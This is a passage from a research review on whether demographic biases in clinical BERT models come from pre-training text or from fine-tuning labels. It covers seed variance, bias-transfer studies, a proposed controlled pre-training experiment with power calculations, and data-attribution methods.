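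Changes in individual predictions can cancel out in an average, so these results don't establish how much the response to "African American" or "woman" would vary over a whole test set. Studies of group differences come closer to measuring this. According to *Same Model, Different People* (2026), Ganesh and colleagues found that measures of fairness between groups varied substantially across training runs because of randomness in training. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found the same in a speech recognition model trained with six seeds. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the spread between seeds was 2.7 times as wide as the uncertainty interval calculated from a single run, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings.

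The seed alone can change which of two methods scores higher. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) used BiomedBERT, the current name of PubMedBERT, to select relevant research articles, with subject headings assigned either by experts or automatically. The score was the proportion of reading saved while still finding 95% of the relevant articles. On opioids, with identical training data and settings, expert headings scored lower than automatic ones with four seeds, by up to 0.127, and higher with the fifth, by 0.082.

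When a group is small, a single prediction can also change its results a lot. In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, the test set had only nine diabetic patients over 50, so identifying one more of them raised the proportion found by 11 percentage points. Van Aken and colleagues avoided this problem in testing by editing every test note, but that can't make up for having only seven transgender cases in the training data.

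### Comparison with the differences between corpora

The clearest accuracy difference between the Berlin models, PubMedBERT's lead of 0.9 points over BioBERT on diagnoses, is larger than chance in fine-tuning would usually produce. On MNLI, accuracy varied by 1.2 points over 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, or 0.34 for the difference between two single runs. By that standard, CORe's lead over BioBERT is borderline, at 0.7 points in the 2022 study and 0.6 when neither model uses ICD+. PubMedBERT's lead also recurred on MIMIC-IV. It could still reflect luck in pre-training, since researchers normally reuse the published checkpoints, but repeated pre-training had little effect on MNLI accuracy. D'Amour's 100 models, from five pre-training runs, all scored within one point of each other.

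It is less certain how much mortality scores vary with the seed. MNLI has about 393,000 training examples, while the admission-note task has about 34,000 notes and only 3,600 deaths. The paraphrase task, with about 3,700 training pairs, had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If mortality scores varied that much, two runs would typically differ by about 1.1 points, and PubMedBERT's drop of 1.8 points in the 2024 re-run would not be unusual.

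The behavioural differences are harder to judge because the general-language studies use other scales. Changing a patient's gender moved the average mortality prediction by 0.09 in log-odds for CORe and 0.04 for BioBERT. Variation between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.035, equivalent to moving a 10% risk to 10.3%, would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. Without repeated runs, there is little reason to attribute the difference to CORe's extra pre-training.

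The general-language results probably apply best to ethnicity and to transgender patients. Models had trouble with the HANS pairs because MNLI contains few examples that penalise the shortcut. Hospital notes also contain few examples that would teach a model how to respond to "transgender", and many give it little to learn from about ethnicity. Fine-tuning constrains the response to age much more, because using age correctly improves accuracy somewhat on most notes. But the constraint may be loose, because other details in a note also indicate age.

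BioBERT differs greatly from CORe in that it does not use age below 90 when predicting mortality. Small random variation would not explain this difference, but some of McCoy's runs learned a rule that others missed, so BioBERT's mortality model could be a run that missed the age pattern. Fine-tuning BioBERT on the mortality labels again with new seeds would test this without any new pre-training.

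## Whether learned associations come from pre-training or from fine-tuning data

PubMedBERT predicts drug abuse more often when a note describes the patient as African American. The model may have learned this link from its pre-training corpus and retained it through fine-tuning, or it may have learned it from the labelled hospital notes used for fine-tuning.

If an association comes from pre-training, it should already exist in the pre-trained checkpoint, differ between models pre-trained on different text, and remain if researchers remove it from the labelled notes used for fine-tuning. If it comes from the labelled notes, it should match those notes, including their accidental features, and appear in any model trained on them, even one without pre-training. Both sources can also contribute, with the labelled notes supplying the association and pre-training affecting how readily a model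 learns it.

A simplified calculation suggests where carry-over is most likely. Suppose a word has a single weight, which starts at w₀ after pre-training, and the labelled notes favour the value w*. If each training step closes part of the gap in proportion to how often the word occurs, the final weight is

w = w* + (w₀ − w*) · e^(−*k* · *f*),

where *f* is the share of notes containing the word and *k* is the amount of training. With *k* = 3, a word in every note keeps 5% of its original gap, a word in a tenth of the notes keeps 74%, and a word in seven of 34,000 notes keeps more than 99.9%. Responses to age and gender, which most notes state, should therefore follow the labels, while responses to "transgender" should come almost entirely from pre-training. BERT is less tidy than this. Its words share most of their weights, and its usual optimiser takes relatively large steps for weights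 that rarely receive an update.

### Predictions compared with the MIMIC-III records

Van Aken and colleagues compared the models' responses with how often each outcome occurs in the training notes. For diagnoses, the age results suggest that the models learned the associations from the labelled notes used in fine-tuning. All three models follow the training data's age curves, but in a flattened form. They also reproduce an odd drop in irregular heartbeat between ages 73 and 74. PubMedBERT and BioBERT are unlikely to have picked this up from research articles and most likely learned it from the labelled notes.

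The accidental peaks and troughs in CORe's mortality curve are less clear evidence, because CORe had already trained on many of the same patients' outcomes before fine-tuning and could have learned them then or during fine-tuning.

For gender, the deviations in the training data are about ten times larger than those in the predictions. Van Aken's group infers that the models treat gender as one factor among several. The two sets of deviations also measure different things, since the data figures compare different patients, while the test changes only a few words about the same patient. Suppose a heart condition is ten percentage points more common in men, and nine of those points are explained by other details in the notes, such as earlier heart attacks. A model that had learned the labels perfectly would then raise its prediction by only one point when "woman" was changed to "man". The tenfold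 gap is therefore compatible with learning entirely from the labelled notes.

The source of the association is harder to identify for transgender patients, whom only seven notes mention. At 11 codes per note, those notes have about 77 codes in total, so the great majority of the 1,266 codes never appear with the word "transgender". Even a diagnosis that 10% of all patients have would be missing from a random group of seven 48% of the time (0.9⁷). A model that learned from these notes would therefore lower most of its predictions for transgender patients, as PubMedBERT does. But CORe and BioBERT were trained on the same seven notes, and their predictions change much less.

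PubMedBERT's match with the data could be a coincidence, though. Nearly every diagnosis is rarer in that group, so any general drop in the model's predicted probabilities would look like a match. Deleting the seven notes and fine-tuning again would show whether they caused the response.

Diagnoses also vary strongly by ethnicity in the training data, and PubMedBERT reproduces more of that variation than the other two models. The labelled notes can therefore explain much of what the models learned, but not why they learned it to different degrees. Pre-training, the random seed and differences in fine-tuning could each have caused this.

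### Changing the pre-trained model before fine-tuning

The bias transfer hypothesis is the claim that social biases in a pre-trained model carry over into its behaviour after fine-tuning. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested it by altering RoBERTa in several ways, fine-tuning each version and measuring how its biases changed.

They measured bias on two tasks. In the first, the model identifies a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. They divided how often the model recognises, say, surgeons whose biographies originally used "she" by the same rate for "he". In the second, the model flags toxic comments, and they measured how often it wrongly flags comments that mention an identity such as "gay" or "Jewish".

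The table shows how closely the pattern of bias after each change matched that of an unaltered model. A correlation of 1 means that the same occupations or identities fared worst, in the same proportions.

| Change | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Very strong debiasing of the pre-trained model | 0.96 | |
| Equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies in fine-tuning | 0.94 | |
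| No identity terms in the fine-tuning comments | | 0.93 |
| No identity terms and no pre-training | | 0.09 |

A model without pre-training had almost the same biases on biographies as ordinary RoBERTa, which strongly suggests that the biases came from the fine-tuning data. Debiasing weakened the pre-trained model's associations between pronouns and occupations, as intended, but the fine-tuned model still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. The result for comments is less clear because accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4% without pre-training, and a poor classifier's biases may differ simply because it is less accurate.

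The last two rows show when biases do carry over from pre-training. When Steed and colleagues removed every mention of an identity from the fine-tuning comments, the pre-trained model kept nearly all its biases. It classed the single word "gay" as toxic. They suggest it had learned from its pre-training corpus how people use such words online. The model without pre-training had no such source, and its biases no longer resembled the original ones.

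This fits the calculation above, in which pre-training dominates when the labelled data provide little evidence. But the same study found that a few mentions of a term in the fine-tuning data were enough to give a model without pre-training the usual biases. Even a few labelled examples can evidently influence a model, so seven notes might be enough to affect PubMedBERT.

Steed's group also used regression to compare the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning data. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of recognition rates. A change in the pre-trained model's pronoun preference equal to the one debiasing produced for nurses went with only a 0.5% change in that ratio. Yet when the researchers equalised the pronouns, the bias remained, so the pronoun share must be a proxy for other differences between the biographies.

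Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found direct evidence for that explanation. They repeated the experiments on BERT Base with broadly the same results, then searched BERT's vocabulary for words with vectors close to those of "he" and "she". Removing the top 75 of these words from the fine-tuning biographies reduced the pre-trained model's bias for every occupation. Admission notes also contain many such words, including "husband", "prostate" and "pregnancy". Balancing the number of men and women in the labelled notes might therefore do little to change a model's response to gender.

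Some evidence from fine-tuned models supports carry-over. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes models first trained on one task with an objective that penalised bias. The researchers then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the models on another task without that penalty, and some of the reduction in bias survived. The first round of training changed weights throughout the model, whereas the debiasing in Steed's study edited word vectors. The failure of that debiasing doesn't establish that a different pre-training corpus would also have no effect.

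These results may not apply to hospital notes for two further reasons. The biographies supplied over 300,000 training examples, about nine times as many as the admission notes, so fine-tuning on their labels could overwrite more of what the model had learned in pre-training. Steed and colleagues also measured differences in error rates between groups of real texts, which may not match how much a prediction changes when someone edits one word.

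### Adding hospital notes to SciBERT

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, measured gender associations in SciBERT, a BERT model pre-trained on scientific articles, before and after continuing its pre-training on MIMIC-III notes. They gave both models sentences such as "this is a 45 yo [blank] with a pmh of diabetes", where "pmh" means past medical history, and compared the probabilities of male and female words in the blank.

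For each word, the score is log(p / p₀), where p is the word's probability with the disease named and p₀ is its probability with the disease hidden. Dividing by p₀ adjusts for any general tendency to predict male or female words. The table gives the average male score minus the average female score, calculated from the published figures. A positive number means that naming the disease makes male words more likely relative to female words.

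| Topic | SciBERT | After MIMIC-III notes | Men among patients with the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | −0.19 | 1.86 | 64.6% |
| Heart disease | −0.13 | 0.62 | 58.7% |
| Addiction | −0.11 | 0.54 | 57.4% |
| Painkillers | −0.83 | −0.18 | 56.9% |
| Diabetes | −0.15 | 1.07 | 56.3% |
| Hypertension | −0.02 | 0.84 | 55.8% |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 0.04 | 0.72 | 51.9% |
| Mental illness | −0.25 | 0.35 | 48.4% |

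The gender difference was statistically significant for two of the eight topics in SciBERT and for seven after training on the hospital notes. This suggests that hospital text can change a BERT model's associations between gender and disease, at least before fine-tuning. The two models had the same vocabulary and starting weights, but the one trained on the notes also had more training.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model shifted towards the majority gender in the notes. That holds for most topics, but mental illness shifted towards men even though slightly more of those patients were women. The size of the shifts is also hard to explain by patient numbers. About 56% of the patients in their diagnosis tasks were men, the same share as among patients with hypertension, so mentioning hypertension should barely affect the model's guess about gender. The hypertension score of 0.84 instead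 corresponds to multiplying the odds of a male word by about 2.3, although this is a rough estimate because the score averages over several words for each gender. The model seems to have learned something besides patient numbers, perhaps which words doctors tend to use in that kind of sentence.

Some racial associations were present before training on hospital notes. In one illustrative example, SciBERT, which had been trained only on scientific text, completed a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent" with the patient being sent to hospital if white and to prison if Black.

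Zhang's group then used the MIMIC-trained model for 57 prediction tasks, covering death in hospital and various diagnoses. They froze the BERT weights and trained a small network on top, which also received the patient's age and illness severity scores. Recall, the share of true cases that a model detects, differed significantly between men and women on 13 tasks and was higher for men on eight of them. Hispanic patients had significantly lower recall on seven tasks and higher recall on none. Gaps were most common between insurance groups. Patients on Medicare, the US public scheme mainly for people over 65, differed from others on 33 tasks, usually with higher recall.

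At the 95% level, about three of 57 tasks would show a gap by chance, so the smaller counts could be due to chance, but many gaps in ethnicity and insurance remained after correction for multiple tests. It is less certain that pre-training caused these gaps. Zhang's group did not run SciBERT on the same tasks, and the network on top of the pre-trained model could have learned the gaps from the labels. The group says it did not try to separate the sources of bias.

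One study tried to remove gender information from BERT during pre-training. It trained a second network to predict the patient's gender from BERT's vectors, and trained BERT to make those predictions fail. The number of tasks with a recall gap between genders fell from 13 to 9, while the number with a gap in false alarms stayed at 20. However, a new classifier could still recover gender from the resulting vectors, so they still contained gender information. This weakens the results as evidence against carry-over, even with frozen weights, where carry-over should be strongest.

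### Nine models and three corpora

A larger experiment varied the training corpus and measured how models responded to a patient's ethnicity, age and gender. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine models from scratch, pairing each of three architectures (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) with each of three corpora. HC4 consists mainly of biomedical and other scientific articles, and SlimPajama and FineWeb are general collections made up largely of web pages. Each model trained on 89 billion tokens and had between 124 and 179 million weights, not much more than BERT Base.

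The researchers took exam cases about patients in pain and made versions that named an ethnicity, gender or age group, plus a neutral version. They compared the probabilities each model gave to various drugs. Their score is the number of drugs that became significantly more probable than in the neutral version, minus the number that became significantly less probable.

Models pre-trained on HC4 tended to favour painkillers more when the case described an Asian or Black patient. Models pre-trained on general text tended to do the opposite, at least for opioids in Asian patients and other painkillers in Black patients. For elderly patients, the HC4 models favoured opioids less, while the general models favoured pain relief more. Pre-training text can therefore affect whether a patient's description makes a model favour a treatment more or less.

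The results also varied with architecture. On HC4, the GPT-2 model made opioids less probable for women, while the Llama and Mistral models tended towards more pain relief. Maslenkova and colleagues built a separate vocabulary for each corpus and apparently trained each combination once, so vocabulary and chance may account for part of the differences. The score also counts drugs regardless of the size of each change, so a consistent but tiny shift can look large. Because nobody fine-tuned these models on patient outcomes, the experiment can't show how much of the corpus effect would remain after fine-tuning.

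### Word counts in corpora and model outputs

Many studies leave the corpus as it is and check whether its contents match what a model produces. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, did this for medical abbreviations and disputed health claims. Because an abbreviation such as "CA" can mean cancer or California, they used GPT-4o to check samples and estimated how many documents used each abbreviation in its medical sense. Across models, the correlation between these estimates and accuracy in expanding the abbreviations was 0.56 to 0.72, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for raw counts.

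Terms that are common in hospital notes can be rare in public text. For 100 terms from MIMIC-IV, the correlation between frequency in the notes and frequency in Dolma, a large open corpus, was only 0.15. The abbreviation "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in the discharge notes, but only an estimated 12 documents in Dolma use it with that meaning. All the models that Jia and colleagues tested on the abbreviation failed except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

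Among documents taking a position on the disputed claims, the estimated share in support was highest for the claims that fluoridated water causes cancer (61% in Dolma) and that magnets help arthritis (66%). None of the three models with open corpora denied either claim. The share of supporting documents predicted the models' answers better than the number did. About 46,000 documents in Dolma support a link between vaccines and autism, compared with 330 for magnets and arthritis, but many more documents reject the vaccine claim. If demographic associations work similarly, a model could learn little from a corpus that often mentions a link between a group and a disease when other passages contradict it.

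With only 12 claims, this is suggestive at best. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. Four general models supported 10% of the claims when asked whether there was evidence for them and 31% when asked how the supposed effect worked. Performance on abbreviations also depends on more than the corpus. Four Llama models trained on the same corpus scored from 54% to 71% on the MIMIC-IV terms, and the largest model scored highest.

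Jia's group also reports a comparison closer to an experiment, between Llama 2 and MeLLaMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pre-training on data that included MIMIC notes. MeLLaMA scored 84% on those terms, compared with 61% for Llama 2 at the same size. Part of that gain may come from MeLLaMA having trained on the notes the test terms came from.

Other researchers have applied the same approach to demographic links. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compares how often diseases and demographic groups appear together in common training datasets with GPT-4's outputs and with real disease rates in the United States. The real rates are useful because the datasets and GPT-4 may agree simply because both are accurate. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the study uses these datasets as a substitute. *How far can bias go?* (2024) avoids that problem by comparing gendered words near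 220 occupations in Dolma with the answers of OLMo, a model trained on Dolma.

Even if a model's associations match those in the right pre-training corpus, it may have learned them from the fine-tuning data. In Steed's study, RoBERTa's biases before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.43 on biographies and 0.59 on comments. Most of this correlation disappeared once the regression included the fine-tuning data, because the pre-training and fine-tuning texts reflect the same society. PubMed articles, MIMIC-III notes and real patients likewise share many associations between disease, age and gender, so a clinical model's associations could match its pre-training corpus even if it learned them all from the fine-tuning labels.

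### Bias transfer in larger models

Recent work on text-generating models finds more carry-over than Steed's group did. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues compared models' gender bias in linking pronouns to occupations with and without task instructions. They used the same measure of bias in both conditions because earlier studies often used different measures before and after adaptation and got conflicting results. For four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, the correlation between the two conditions was at least 0.94.

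Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so strong carry-over is expected. A high correlation doesn't mean the bias stays the same size. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with instructions, although the same occupations remained the most affected. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) provide a closer parallel to the BERT question in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases in reasoning and judgement, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models with the same pre-training were more alike in their biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pre-training. The result was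 the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

However, OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, vocabulary and training objective as well as text, so the experiment shows the effect of the pre-trained model as a whole, not of its corpus alone. Instruction data also rarely address irrelevant numbers directly, whereas every labelled hospital note links a patient's description to an outcome. Fine-tuning on such notes is therefore more likely than instruction tuning to replace an association learned in pre-training.

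In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed one model, OLMo 3, through each published stage of training. They used 4,442 questions to study arbitrary preferences, such as always naming the monarch when asked for a random butterfly. They called a preference deep if the model kept it when the question came up in 30 everyday scenarios, and shallow if it depended on the original wording.

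| Stage of training | Deep preferences | Shallow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After fine-tuning on instructions | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Instruction fine-tuning changed some deep preferences, although their totals stayed stable. Among the preferences most robust to rewording after fine-tuning, 62.3% had the same answer as the pre-trained model, so fine-tuning had changed the favourite answer in more than a third of them. Among the least robust, 20.7% had the same answer.

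Vo and colleagues also searched the public instruction data for examples that could explain 1,590 of these preferences, but found a clear source for only a small fraction. Finding the source of a BERT model's response to "African American" could be just as difficult, even with the complete corpus and all the labelled notes to search.

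## What it takes to attribute a model's behaviour to its pre-training data

In 2022, van Aken and colleagues attributed the differences between BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT to pre-training data. This claim could mean three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that two published checkpoints behave differently when fine-tuned in the same way. To establish this, researchers fine-tune each checkpoint several times with identical labels and settings, then check that the difference between the checkpoints is larger than the variation between runs of the same checkpoint. This requires no new pre-training, but the cause could be anything that differed in how the two checkpoints were produced.

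A corpus effect is an average difference in model behaviour due to the pre-training text alone. Testing for one requires several new pre-training runs on each corpus, with all other training choices unchanged.

A document effect is more specific still, because it means that an identifiable set of documents, such as case reports linking one ethnic group with drug abuse, causes a particular response. To show this, researchers have to remove or edit those documents, pre-train again, and compare the new model with one pre-trained without the same number of similar documents on other subjects.

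Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. A corpus effect may come from thousands of documents that each contribute a little, so no small group stands out. Documents can also have opposite effects that cancel out, making the average effect zero even though individual documents matter.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the choice of corpus in terms of causal inference, with the mixture of sources as the treatment and the model's later performance as the outcome. In those terms, comparing one BioBERT with one PubMedBERT gives a sample of one per treatment, like a drug trial with one patient on each drug.

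Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish between the effects of removing a document, giving it slightly more weight, and replacing the whole mixture of text. An estimate of one of these effects is not an estimate of the others. They also warn that a successful change to the data doesn't prove the explanation behind it. If swapping PubMed for hospital notes changed a model's response to age, the cause could be the notes' subject, their abbreviations or how often they state an age.

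### An experiment to measure the corpus effect

A controlled experiment would involve pre-training BERT Base from scratch on three corpora, with two kinds of vocabulary for each, giving six conditions. No one has yet run this experiment for admission notes.

| Part of the design | Setting | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and objective | BERT Base from random weights, with whole-word masking | Starting weights, type of masking |
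| Corpus | General English, PubMed abstracts or hospital notes, with equal numbers of words | Corpus size |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 entries, either shared or built from each model's own corpus | How words are split |
| Amount of pre-training | Same number of steps, batch size and sequence length | Extra training |
| Fine-tuning | Same labels, same weight on deaths, same effort spent on tuning | ICD+, class balancing, favourable settings |
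| Patients | No notes from validation or test patients in any corpus | Exposure to test outcomes |
| Seeds | Several pre-training seeds, and several fine-tuning seeds for each | Chance |

The shared vocabulary would come from equal parts of the three corpora. All three models would then receive the same word pieces from each admission note, cut off at the same word, so only the pre-training text could cause an average difference between them. The corpus-specific vocabularies would show what changes when each model also has word pieces that suit its own text. But the same compute would then cover different amounts of text, because a well-suited vocabulary fits more words into each sequence.

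Ideally, the hospital corpus would also exclude the patients used for fine-tuning, because CORe's exposure to their outcomes is one source of uncertainty about its results. But those patients account for most adult admissions in MIMIC-III, so most of the hospital text would have to come from elsewhere. Fine-tuning and testing the models on data from a second hospital would help separate the effect of clinical text from the effect of local writing habits.

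For each model, researchers would record AUROC and the average change in log-odds when they edit a patient's age, gender or ethnicity, using harmless edits as a baseline. Eight pre-training seeds per condition would take 48 runs, about as many as Sellam and colleagues trained from scratch for the MultiBERTs study. Fine-tuning each pre-trained model five times would produce 240 models per task.

### Dividing up the variation

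Across all the models in the experiment, the variance of a measured result Q, such as the average response to changing "man" to "woman", is approximately

Var(Q) = σ²(corpus) + σ²(vocabulary) + σ²(pre-training seed) + σ²(fine-tuning seed) + σ²(remainder).

The remainder includes error from the limited number of test notes. It also includes interactions, such as when a hospital vocabulary helps only the model pre-trained on hospital notes. With several seeds in each of the six conditions, researchers can estimate that interaction separately. The corpus term depends on which corpora they include, and would probably be larger if they included general English than if they compared two medical corpora.

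The spread among models fine-tuned from one checkpoint gives the fine-tuning term. To estimate the pre-training term, researchers can average *k* fine-tunings for each checkpoint and take the variance of those averages, but they then have to subtract the fine-tuning variance that remains, σ²(fine-tuning seed) / *k*. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), on models of genetic sequences, reports the two kinds of variation separately, but its pre-training figures come from three runs that were each fine-tuned once, so they also contain the full fine-tuning variance.

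Giving the models the same initial weights would remove only a little of the noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the standard deviation of the loss over five runs of a model with 300 million weights. It was 0.0082 when the initial weights and the order of the text varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Fixing the initial weights removed about a quarter of the variance, although five runs give only a rough estimate.

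Results also vary by chance with which documents end up in the corpus. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), benchmark scores varied across different selections from the same source with a standard deviation of up to 0.56 points, about as much as across training seeds. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found much less variation in loss between three random pools of a billion tokens. To draw conclusions about PubMed text in general, researchers should give each pre-training run its own random sample of abstracts, so that the pre-training term includes variation from both the choice of documents and the seed.

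### How many pre-training runs are enough

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that switching from PubMed text to hospital notes changes the response to gender by 0.05 in log-odds, and that the pre-training and fine-tuning seeds each add variation with a standard deviation of 0.03. With *p* pre-training runs per corpus and *k* fine-tunings per run, the standard error of the difference between the two corpora is

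SE = √( 2 · [ σ²(pre-training seed) / *p* + σ²(fine-tuning seed) / (*p* · *k*) ] ).

A common target is an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 2 · 2.8² · [ σ²(pre-training seed) + σ²(fine-tuning seed) / *k* ] / effect².

With five fine-tunings per pre-training run, the term in brackets is 0.0009 + 0.00018 = 0.00108. The required number of pre-training runs per corpus is then 15.68 × 0.00108 / 0.0025 = 6.8, which rounds up to seven. A t-test with so few runs needs about one more run per corpus.

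| Fine-tunings per pre-training run | Runs per corpus to detect 0.05 | Runs per corpus to detect 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 46 |
| 5 | 7 | 28 |
| 20 | 6 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 23 |

Fine-tuning each pre-trained model a few times is worthwhile, but going beyond about five barely reduces the number of pre-training runs needed, because *k*, the number of fine-tunings per run, reduces only the variance from fine-tuning. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pre-training runs.

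Suppose a research group has only one checkpoint per corpus and fine-tunes each 100 times. The average for each checkpoint is precise, but the difference between them still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.0009), or 0.042. Even with no corpus effect, a gap of 0.05 or more would appear about 24% of the time. If the group treated the 100 fine-tunings as independent evidence about the corpus, it would calculate a standard error of 0.004 and find a "significant" effect about 85% of the time. It would have detected a real difference between the two checkpoints but would be wrong to attribute that difference to the corpus.

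Real effects can be easier to detect. In the MultiBERTs study, swapping pronouns in the corpus changed the bias measure by about twice the standard deviation between seeds. For an effect of that size, the formula gives four runs per corpus. *ReScraper* (2026) pre-trained a model with 400 million weights five times on each of two web corpora cleaned by different methods. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations below 0.004. The worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other, so five seeds were more than enough to detect that difference in accuracy.

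### The shortage of hospital text

Hospital notes are the hardest of the three corpora to obtain. The 20 clinical datasets that Sounack and colleagues combined contain perhaps only 2 billion words, nearly all from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Removing the validation and test patients leaves even less text. NYU's larger collection contains identifying details, so outside researchers can't simply repeat the pre-training.

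PubMed offers more text than the hospital collection, even without full-text articles, so a fair comparison has to account for size. One solution is to cut every corpus to the size of the hospital collection. This isolates the effect of the kind of text, but discards most of what makes PubMed useful in practice. The other is to keep the larger corpora whole and repeat the hospital notes until all models have processed equal amounts of text. This compares the corpora as developers would use them, but can't separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of its variety.

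Some repetition is unavoidable even with equal corpora. BERT's original pre-training was equivalent to over 60 passes through 2 billion words. NYUTron made even more passes through its notes, and the training program can make the repetition less extreme by hiding different words each time.

Repetition can still change which corpus performs best. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) found that when compute was plentiful and data scarce, unfiltered web text eventually matched or outperformed filtered text. Matlin and colleagues cite similar results from training runs that repeated a filtered collection after using it up. The result of comparing PubMed and hospital text at a single training length could therefore reverse with longer training. Comparing checkpoints from several points in pre-training would show whether it does.

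### Controlled comparisons of other corpora

The largest experiment of this kind outside medicine is *DataDecide*, by Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025). They pre-trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three seeds. Models of the same size had the same configuration and processed the same number of tokens. The corpora included well-known web collections and versions with one source removed or a stricter quality filter.

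Magnusson and colleagues ran all three seeds to the end only at the largest model size. At smaller sizes, they stopped the two extra seeds after a quarter of the training. At the largest size, on most of the ten test tasks, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points of accuracy for some corpora. With one seed per corpus, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance.

They also asked whether small models can predict which corpus is better for large ones. Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of 150-million-weight models identified the better of two corpora for billion-weight models in about 80% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Extrapolating trends over several sizes did no better. Predictions were most reliable on tasks where results varied a lot between corpora and little between seeds. Scoring the probability assigned to the right answer, instead of counting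 right answers, often helped. A hospital experiment should likewise measure changes in log-odds rather than count the predictions that cross a threshold.

The project took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, more than most hospital research groups could afford. BERT Base is smaller than the models used for the 150-million-weight ranking, so its 48 runs would cost far less. However, *DataDecide* tested multiple-choice accuracy, so its results don't show how much a corpus changes a model's responses to patient characteristics.

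Other researchers use a single corpus and remove one subject from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which amounted to 8.4% of the main corpus. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that all models were trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities, and made them resistant to attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning.

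That is good evidence that what is left out of pre-training can still be missing after fine-tuning. The parallel with hospital models is limited, because fine-tuning on admission notes could reintroduce a missing association.

For the last part of one version's training, O'Brien and colleagues put back documents that contained listed terms but that a classifier judged harmless, which kept the share of scientific material similar. A study that removed case reports about Black patients would need the same precaution, because otherwise it would also reduce the total number of case reports, and that reduction could explain any change in the model.

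Adding text to the training data is a different intervention from removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added artificial documents that described AI positively, to improve models' behaviour. Also filtering out existing discussion of AI brought only marginal further gains.

Editing documents is more precise than deleting them. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) chose test questions on which a model showed some behaviour, found training documents that might explain it, edited those documents, and reran only the part of pre-training that used them, starting from a saved checkpoint. In one case they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned particular professions. The edits measurably changed the models' knowledge and biases, but did not fully account for either. Someone could do the same with PubMed abstracts that mention both a disease and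 a patient's gender. The method can miss associations the model learned before the checkpoint, because it leaves earlier training unchanged.

### Estimating a document's influence without retraining

PubMed contains millions of abstracts, so nobody can remove them one at a time and pre-train again. Influence functions estimate the result from a model that already exists. For a training document *z* and a prediction *q*, the score is

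influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*).

The loss, L, measures how wrong the model is. The gradient ∇L(*z*) describes how training on the document pushes each weight, and ∇L(*q*) describes which changes in the weights would affect the prediction. The document supports the prediction if the two gradients line up and works against it if they point in opposite directions. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the importance of directions in which a small change in the weights would raise the loss steeply.

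For BERT Base, H would have 110 million rows and as many columns, or about 12 quadrillion numbers, so all practical methods approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. It describes the effect of a very small change in a document's weight, whereas deleting thousands of documents is a large change.

Researchers check attribution scores by removing random parts of the training data, retraining the model each time, and calculating the rank correlation between the results predicted from the scores and the actual results. A correlation of 1 means the method put all the results in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

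### How well the estimates predict retraining

The usual attribution methods do poorly on pre-training data. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) retrained a language model with 50 million weights on different subsets of a 10-billion-token collection. Predictions from two established methods, TRAK and TracIn, had average correlations of 0.12 and 0.17 with the retraining results. Both methods add up separate scores for each document, which fails when documents overlap. If two abstracts report the same finding, removing one may change nothing unless the other is removed too. *GRASP* included a penalty for such overlap and reached 0.36, which is clearly better but still predicts the effect of any single change to the corpus only weakly.

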